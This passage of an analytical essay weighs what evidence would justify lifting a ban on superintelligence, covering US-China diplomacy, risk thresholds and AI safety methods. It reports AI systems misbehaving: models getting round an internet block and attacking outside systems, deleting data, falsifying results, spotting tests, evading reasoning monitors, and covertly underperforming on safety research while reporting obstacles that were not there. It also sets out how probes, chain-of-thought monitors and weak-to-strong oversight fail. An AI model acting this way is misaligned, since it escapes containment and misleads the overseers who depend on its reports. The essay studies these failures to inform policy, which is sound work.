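The incident channel is also more limited than it sounds. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it had no starting date, and that the two sides had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. A working channel could still be valuable, because a quick explanation from Beijing might prevent a retaliatory attack if Chinese software agents accidentally broke into an American power company. But it would not give anyone the right to inspect a data centre.

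The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Rendall and colleagues would welcome such an exchange. They think joint research on safety might succeed even if everything else fails, since no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and they suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums.

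The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The only source for the agreement is therefore the American side, and neither side has described a way to verify it. Xi and President Biden made a similar but narrower statement in 2024, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment limits the development of AI, and a superintelligence would be just as dangerous without a connection to weapons.

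In the United States, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. It is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. The outside auditors might one day supply evidence that a treaty body could use, but the accord binds no other country and doesn't require anyone to stop development.

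Smaller countries have gone further in their public statements. On 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries, about a ninth of the UN's members, in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads. The declaration is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but also with building superintelligence and promising to be careful.

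### What they have only said

The day after the 22 countries acted, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Aguirre writes that President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that countries should cooperate, adopt common standards for testing models and disclose incidents better. None of those requests amounts to a ban. Aguirre asked for more, including licences for AI companies and a halt to developing AI that improves itself.

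Before meeting Xi in September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). He took the same position in Shenzhen, where he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI but accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. Bessent has gone further, saying that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that reasons this way believes *w* is high and *c* is low, so under the inequality it has no reason to sign.

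Xi sounds more open to joint rules. In Shenzhen he called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. In July, at a conference in Shanghai, he had asked for shared rules and technical standards. But he has not asked for a halt, and he risks little by recommending cooperation when the other side is certain to refuse. Roussel and colleagues report that critics of a ban also point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced, shortly after the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. An offer to admit inspectors to Alibaba's data centres would be much better evidence of Xi's intentions than another speech.

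The two governments also still disagree over chips. Washington issued a new rule on renting them abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the resulting friction. Bessent says China may buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence but has ordered few because it wants to build its own supply chain, which he thinks is many years behind. If so, export controls are pushing China towards chips that a treaty body would find harder to count. They also remove one possible incentive for China to join a ban, unless Washington is prepared to relax them in return for inspections.

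Britain is unlikely to lead a campaign for a worldwide ban soon, since its ministers have declined to support Alex Sobel's bill, which would have required them to seek one.

### The G20 summit in December

The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi planned to come. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The G20's members produce around 85 percent of the world's output and have about two-thirds of its people, so an agreement among them would cover nearly every country that could build a superintelligence.

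The agenda makes such an agreement very unlikely. The United States holds the G20 presidency this year, and its three themes are new technologies, secure energy supplies and limits on regulatory burdens (Stimson Center, *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E Consultation Synthesis Report*, 2026). In July, sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) said that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. The two leaders will probably spend much of their time on tariffs, because their countries' trade truce expires on 10 January.

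Trump and Xi could still take a small step towards a treaty without calling it one. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their agreement all at once, and would begin with measures that build confidence and make each side's work more visible. The incident channel is one such measure. To make it useful, the two leaders would have to set a starting date and agree on what counts as an incident.

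## What would have to be shown before the ban is lifted

If the United States and China ever agreed to a conditional ban, they would also need a way to tell when they could end it. Advocates usually ask for evidence that superintelligence would be controllable and aligned, but that claim is too general to test. A testable version has to specify a system, a setting, an outcome to avoid, the highest tolerable probability of that outcome, and who will judge the evidence.

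For controllability, the claim might be that every copy of a system stops within a minute of an order to stop, even if the system tries to prevent it. Engineers can measure how quickly the copies stop. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that halts further output from its research models within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Showing that a system would stop even if it resisted is much harder, because a model will also pass the test if it has no goal of staying on or isn't clever enough to interfere. Testers would learn more by training a model to resist and then trying to stop it.

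Calling a system aligned is a claim about how it would behave if nobody could stop it. Testers can't safely create that situation, so they have to simulate it, and a system cleverer than they are might recognise the simulation.

The setting matters because the same weights can be harmless on one isolated computer and dangerous as ten thousand copies with internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. During training, the company relies heavily on isolating and monitoring the model because it can't yet fully rely on alignment.

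Under a ban, scientists couldn't legally build the system they need evidence about, as OpenAI can now. They would instead have to make a claim about a method, for instance that any system trained in a certain way, up to a certain size, would be safe. They would have to support that claim with theory and experiments on weaker systems.

The burden of proof would fall on whoever wants to build, and an obvious objection is that nobody can prove a technology completely safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that developers can't reduce the risks to zero but can make them very small with the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei is surely right that the risks can't be reduced to zero, so the remaining questions are how small they must be and how anyone would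 know they are that small.

### How small a risk

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on acceptable risk. The American nuclear regulator's benchmarks, per reactor per year, are 1 in 10,000 for serious damage to the core and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can get away. The table compares such limits with estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, including those by Bengio and Amodei that Scher and colleagues quote.

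| Event | Limit or estimate | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage (American benchmark) | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year |
| Large early release of radioactivity (American benchmark) | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor per year |
| Nuclear accident that kills 100 or more (British limit) | 1 in 100,000 | Per site per year |
| The same (level that British regulators aim for) | 1 in 10 million | Per site per year |
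| Technical failure that destroys an airliner | 1 in a billion | Per flight hour, for each type of failure |
| Human extinction from AI (many experts) | About 1 in 10 | Once |
| AI "turns out catastrophic" (Bengio, 2023) | 1 in 5 | Once |
| AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation (Amodei) | 1 in 10 to 1 in 4 | Once |

The gap in probability is smaller than it seems because the units differ. A 10 percent risk of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met the American benchmark for large releases, the chance of a large release somewhere would be about 0.44 percent a year. The two probabilities are nearly the same, but extinction would kill eight billion people, while a large release might kill thousands.

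A limit for superintelligence should therefore be much stricter than one for a reactor, but it can't be tightened in proportion to the number of deaths. Eight billion is 80 million times the hundred deaths in the British limit. Dividing the limit by 80 million gives 1 in 8 trillion per year, which no experiment could demonstrate. A treaty would have to allow a higher risk, such as one in a million over the system's whole life. That would still mean 8,000 expected deaths, and scientific evidence can't settle whether that is acceptable.

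Companies' own standards mostly don't include such numbers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He proposed this in May 2025, modeling it on the calculation physicists made before the first atomic test to check that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. He calls the probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who reportedly would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been above about three in a million. Tegmark estimates that the probability of losing control in a race to build human-level AI is over 90 percent.

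His pessimism draws partly on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with Joshua Engels and other colleagues. They had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games and extrapolated to a gap of 400 points on Elo, the chess rating scale, where the stronger player is a ten-to-one favourite. At that gap, the supervisor would succeed 52 percent of the time when judging a debate, but only about 10 percent of the time when looking for sabotage hidden in code. Estimating the probability of losing control of the Earth from these games requires a large further extrapolation.

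Nobody has equations that predict a trained model's goals, as the physicists of 1945 had for nuclear reactions. A company that needed a low risk estimate could get one by choosing its assumptions. Suppose it has three safeguards, each of which fails 1 percent of the time. All three fail together one time in a million if the failures are independent, but 1 percent of the time if a single trick defeats them all. Tegmark would have several companies do the calculation and compare results, which might at least expose such differences in assumptions.

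### How many trials it takes

Testing can establish a system's failure rate without a theory of how it works. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same formula gives the chance that a secret project stays hidden for *n* years, where *p* is the chance of detection in each year.

To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough trials to bring this below 5 percent. A system that really failed that often would then produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. Solving for *n* gives roughly

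*n* = 3 / *p*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. The last column of the table assumes that each trial takes a day and that testers run a thousand copies at once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

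A single failure raises the second figure to about 47,000. And a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not very safe for a system that runs all the time. If a superintelligence had one chance a day to do something irreversible and took it one time in 10,000, the chance of disaster within ten years would be 31 percent.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Regulators would have learned no more from testing 30,000 of these cars in the same laboratory than from testing one.

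Behavioral tests alone can't rule out that an AI is deceptive. Suppose testers start with a 10 percent suspicion that a system has bad goals and behaves well whenever it might be in a test. A system like that would pass 30,000 trials at least as easily as an honest one, so after a perfect record the suspicion should still be at least 10 percent. Testers need another kind of evidence to reduce it, such as a reading of the system's goals from its weights.

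### From weaker systems to stronger ones

During a ban, nearly all trials would be on systems much weaker than a superintelligence, and some of those systems' good behaviour would result from their weakness. A model that can't copy itself to another computer will pass any test that detects only successful escapes, but this is little evidence of how a successor that can copy itself would behave. Supervision also gets harder as systems become more capable. A programmer can check a page of code from a model, but not a million lines that use ideas she has never seen. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models have already become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown.

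Anyone deciding whether to lift a ban would most want to know whether a safety method still works on the next, more capable generation of models, and each generation provides only one trial. By the same formula, five generations without a loss of control would rule out only failure rates above 45 percent.

People who favour building step by step reply that the steps can be small. If a safety method kept working through many small increases in capability, by a margin that testers could measure, that would be decent evidence that it would work for the next one. This seems right for most steps. But the step to a system that can defeat its supervisors may look no bigger beforehand than the others, and after it nobody may be able to correct a mistake. A ban that stopped training at 10^24 FLOP would also stop the sequence well before that step.

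### Mathematical proof

A proof could in principle cover every case, including those no tester thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, describes three things developers would need. The first is a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The second is a safety specification, which states precisely what must not happen. The third is a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. If certainty is out of reach, the proof may instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

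For an electricity grid, the world model would describe how generators and power lines respond to commands, and the specification might require the voltage to stay within safe limits. An AI would design the controller and write the proof. Because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, a short program that people understand can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

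Formal proof has worked on small pieces of software. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof, some 200,000 lines long, that the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. But the proof assumed that the processor leaks no information through the timing of its operations, and in 2018 other researchers showed that most modern processors leak information this way. Although the proof contained no mistake, its model of the world was incomplete, and that failure is much more likely when the model has to account for people.

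A proof can also be valid but rest on the wrong specification. For the AI in the earlier example that suppresses reports of power cuts, one could validly prove that reports will stay rare, even if the power cuts continue. For a superintelligence that talks to people, trades and writes software, someone would have to define harm to humanity mathematically and model how billions of people respond to what it tells them. If the ban stayed in place until then, it would probably be permanent. A narrower proof looks more achievable, such as one for a system that can't communicate with anybody and may only submit grid controllers to a verifier. That could justify lifting the ban for that setting alone.

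### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such a case can combine tests, proofs, expert judgement and emergency plans. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after 167 people died in the Piper Alpha fire of 1988. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is "safe enough". There, the phrase means that the risk is not unacceptable, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

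*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, distinguishes four arguments that a developer could make:

- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe
- outside controls would stop it if it tried
- it is trustworthy and wouldn't try, though it could
- other AI systems, which are themselves trustworthy, judge it to be safe

The first argument cannot be made for a superintelligence with any real freedom to act. The next two correspond to controllability and alignment, and a cautious treaty would require both, so that the public would still be protected if one turned out to be false. The fourth relies on another system, whose trustworthiness needs its own safety case.

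A regulator would accept a safety case if independent reviewers, with full access to the system and an incentive to find faults, had tried and failed to refute it. A safety case is unreliable if everyone involved starts by assuming the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for years, and had left hazards unexamined, including the one that probably caused the fire.

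OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, similarly argues that AI developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

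Some of OpenAI's training guidelines can be turned directly into checkable claims. Training should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level above which the run can't go ahead. That is at least an attempt to address the Volkswagen problem, where a system behaves better when it is being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, though, and leave out deployment.

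The judges are the weakest part, because they all work for the company that wants to train the model. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The veto is a real safeguard if one of them is worried, but a treaty body could hardly accept this arrangement from a government it suspected of cheating.

### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, and each time it had to decide when it had enough evidence to start again. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while it worked to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Like a conditional ban, this made resuming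 depend on evidence, but the condition doesn't specify how much. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

The second pause began after a model in training got round a block on internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had called for safety cases three days before resuming, and it announced the restart on 23 October.

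During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways out, including routes to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the faults. The company reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is useful evidence about containing the models of autumn 2026, but the claim is modest because a superintelligence could also exploit routes that are not trivial.

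METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and for longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic itself would decide whether that progress was enough. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to change that. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists among his proposals mandatory safety thresholds, evaluators embedded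 in the companies, and government authority to block models that fail independent tests. He still opposes a pause of all development, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under a ban, developing superintelligence would remain prohibited until someone showed that it could be done safely.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds and, for the first, show that they can monitor the model reliably. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the company saying it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman and Brockman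 also accept that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it far exceeded human understanding. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has to ask for evidence that a system is controllable as well as aligned, as most advocates of a ban do.

OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity takes little computing power to measure, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could make a model more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold by letting it think for longer. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so nobody outside can check them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*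 (2026).

### Who would judge

Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until the catastrophic risks are mitigated, with the treaty's governing council in charge of the limits. This standard allows any kind of evidence, and it leaves the council a lot of room for politics. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the ban, so whichever was behind in AI could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

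The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the opposite weakness. Its council would have 15 members and a quorum of ten. On a plain reading, once the head of the agency had proposed a higher training limit, six votes out of ten could approve it. Exempting a single medical project from the existing limit would take a two-thirds majority, so a government that wanted to end the ban would find it easier to raise the limit for everyone.

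The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would require "broad scientific consensus" before the ban is lifted. This protects against a single captured agency lifting the ban, but there has to be a procedure for establishing consensus, or each side will claim to have one. Someone has to choose the experts, ask them a precise question and set the share who must agree.

The choice of experts could determine whether the ban is lifted. Imagine a panel of 1,000, of whom 600 work for AI companies. If 95 percent of the company researchers and 65 percent of the others think that superintelligence would be safe, 83 percent of the panel agrees. With a threshold of 80 percent, the ban ends. If people with a financial interest can't vote, support drops to 65 percent and the ban stays. But those people include many of the ones who know the systems best, so one answer is to let them testify but not vote.

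Expertise is hard to define too. The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey about extremely bad outcomes from AI had all published at leading AI venues. That is good evidence that they can improve AI, but many of them have never studied how to control it. Specialists in AI safety know more about control, but many chose the field because they were already worried, and a panel of only these specialists might never agree to lift the ban.

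The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of experts. If they are asked "Is superintelligence safe?", each will apply their own standard. It would be better to ask each expert, in secret and before any discussion, for the probability that a particular method leads to a loss of control. Lifting the ban would then require, say, 90 percent of them to answer below a fixed limit. The experts would also have to publish their reasons, because 900 people who all trust the same flawed test provide only one piece of evidence.

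### What the public would have to accept

The Statement's second condition, "strong public buy-in", can't be left to experts. Altman, too, writes that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement should depend on "informed democratic choices" as well as human control. Neither the Statement nor OpenAI's proposal of 30 November explains how the public would decide.

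Polls show strong support for caution, but their wording makes caution easy to support. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 percent figure combines two groups, and evidence of safety might satisfy those who chose "until" but not those who chose "never".

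In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban. Sixty percent supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. That spring, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults, on behalf of a more neutral sponsor, about keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 80 percent were in favor. But someone could support such rules and still oppose a ban.

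All these people answered before the incidents of 2026, and the questions didn't mention what they might lose by waiting. Support for a ban might fall if a question mentioned a delayed cancer treatment, or rise if it mentioned a one-in-ten chance of extinction. A poll on lifting the ban would have to describe a specific system, the remaining risk and the expected benefits, and people would have to trust whoever wrote the description.

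Public consent would also have to extend beyond two rich countries, since a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger people who had never voted on whether to allow it. A treaty could require approval by national parliaments representing, for instance, two-thirds of the world's population, but dictatorships would then be reporting their citizens' consent for them. A worldwide referendum would ask citizens directly, but governments that control the press and count the votes could still decide the result.

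## Whether present evidence meets that standard

Present evidence falls far short of what would justify lifting a ban. Researchers have several ways to check what a model does and why, and some worked well in 2025 and 2026. But nobody has tried them on a system smarter than its examiners, because nobody has built one. Two of the most important methods are also already getting less reliable with the newest models.

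### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and records what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an unusually large one. OpenAI took 54,218 jobs from its staff's work with coding agents and had two models, GPT-6 Astra (released that September) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last part of each job in a simulation. An AI monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, for actions such as deleting a user's data without asking, and Sol 73 times.

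Astra therefore got a serious flag about half as often, or in roughly one of every 1,600 jobs. That may be acceptable for a coding assistant. But a company that gave it a million such jobs a day would see about 630 serious flags, which would be far too many if even one of the flagged actions could be irreversible.

Astra also did better on narrower tests. When it met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it looked for a way around it in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol. In a set of very hard hacking exercises, OpenAI planted an easier, off-limits target. Sol attacked it in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result is limited evidence about other situations. It based the test on its agents' earlier attack on Hugging Face, and testers can design such tests only for failures they already know about.

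Models also increasingly detect that they are being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed this in 9.6 percent of the simulated jobs, and Sol's in 2.8 percent. When OpenAI excluded every job in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is reassuring only if models mention in their written reasoning when they suspect a test.

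Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates of awareness in its own tests of Astra, 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that with so much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

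Britain's AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake. The institute is still investigating, and notes that other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

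Awareness of testing can make a model look worse than it is. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) describes OpenAI research in which models that reasoned a lot about how they were being graded obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A model that thinks it is playing a game may be careless. So testers can't assume that a model will behave either worse or better in real use than in tests, and a superintelligence might recognise every test that people could devise.

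### Reading a model's internal representations

While a model runs, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to ideas such as "this is false". If they could find such patterns reliably, they could check a model's intentions without relying on what it writes or does.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that researchers fit to a model's activations from examples of honest and dishonest answers. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested this on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. When set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers in the test sets.

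These figures are less useful in practice than they sound. If a model deceived its users in one answer out of 10,000, then in a million answers the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptions but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Someone would have to check about a hundred alarms to find each deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

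A more realistic exercise is to hide a goal in a model and see whether investigators can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring of its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using a mixture of internal analysis, questioning and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Access to a model's internals and training data clearly helps. But people had planted this goal, and the model was not capable enough to mislead experts examining its activations.

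Investigators have had less success with misbehaviour that nobody planted. In 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, attacked real computer systems while writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic examined the model's activations to find out whether it believed this. The analysis only "weakly suggested" that in some cases the model's statements might not match its internal state. A safety case for a superintelligence would need a much firmer answer. Probes also depend on examples that people have labelled, and people could not label deception too subtle for them to recognise.

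### Monitoring written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read it for signs of bad intentions. This works because a model usually has to write down intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, much as people do long division on paper, so a complicated plan to cheat should leave traces.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra writes less, and its reasoning more often leaves out the evidence that a monitor needs. It can also control what it writes in its reasoning. In tests, OpenAI told models to solve problems while following a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was around a thousand tokens (word fragments) long, GPT-5.5 obeyed 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent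 and Astra 60.9 percent. When told to answer a trivia question while thinking about anything else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, that alone sometimes made Astra write less, and some of its misbehaviour then escaped the monitor. In that test, monitors that could also see its actions caught every attack. But when OpenAI asked Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, Astra sometimes avoided setting off the most urgent kind of alarm. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so a task that needs long reasoning should still leave traces. However, models need written reasoning for fewer tasks than before. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can do without it may have grown about tenfold.

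This also casts some doubt on Astra's good results in the simulated coding jobs. OpenAI's monitor graded those jobs partly by reading the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Serious flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor could see less. Deleted files are visible whatever a model writes, so this probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer. This design passes data through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It hasn't found the cause, which makes it hard to promise that the next model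 will be easier to monitor.

In November, OpenAI's researchers said that Astra had been abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist when it did safety research, and that monitors had mostly missed this. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as work on AI capabilities or as safety research. It met about 16 percent of the hidden criteria under the first description and 10 percent under the second, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

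Nate Soares of MIRI took this as a sign that OpenAI has no idea what is going on inside its model. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, replied that there is no evidence of a strategy, and that Astra may simply find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them. His explanation fits another finding, that the gap grew by half when researchers told Astra to be careful. Whatever the reason, scientists who relied on such a model to work out whether superintelligence is safe would get worse research without knowing it. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI, OpenAI had already admitted in September that it would probably be unable to catch Astra secretly underperforming.

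OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was more aware of being tested than GPT-6 Astra and better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

All these methods need someone to judge the results, and for a superintelligence the judge would be the weaker party. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the 2025 study on which Tegmark bases part of his pessimism, tried to measure how much that matters. Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get away with something and a "Guard" tries to stop it. They gave every model a separate rating for each role. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with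 probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard whose rating in the game is 200 points below its opponent's wins 24 percent of the time, one 400 points below wins 9 percent, and one 800 points below wins 1 percent. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues fitted a line for each role showing how a model's rating in that role rises with its general ability. The table gives the results for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

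| Game | What the Guard has to do | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in Debate, so its success rate is less of an exception than it looks. The success rates fall further as the gap widens.

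These figures assume that the overseers use a chain of models whenever a chain helps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of five checks works 90 percent of the time, all five work only 59 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues found that a single check was best in games that favour the Houdini.

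The study also found that as models became more capable, they got better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge. In the code game, more capable models produced more sabotage that worked but were no better at hiding it. Researchers might therefore be able to find kinds of oversight that favour the overseer.

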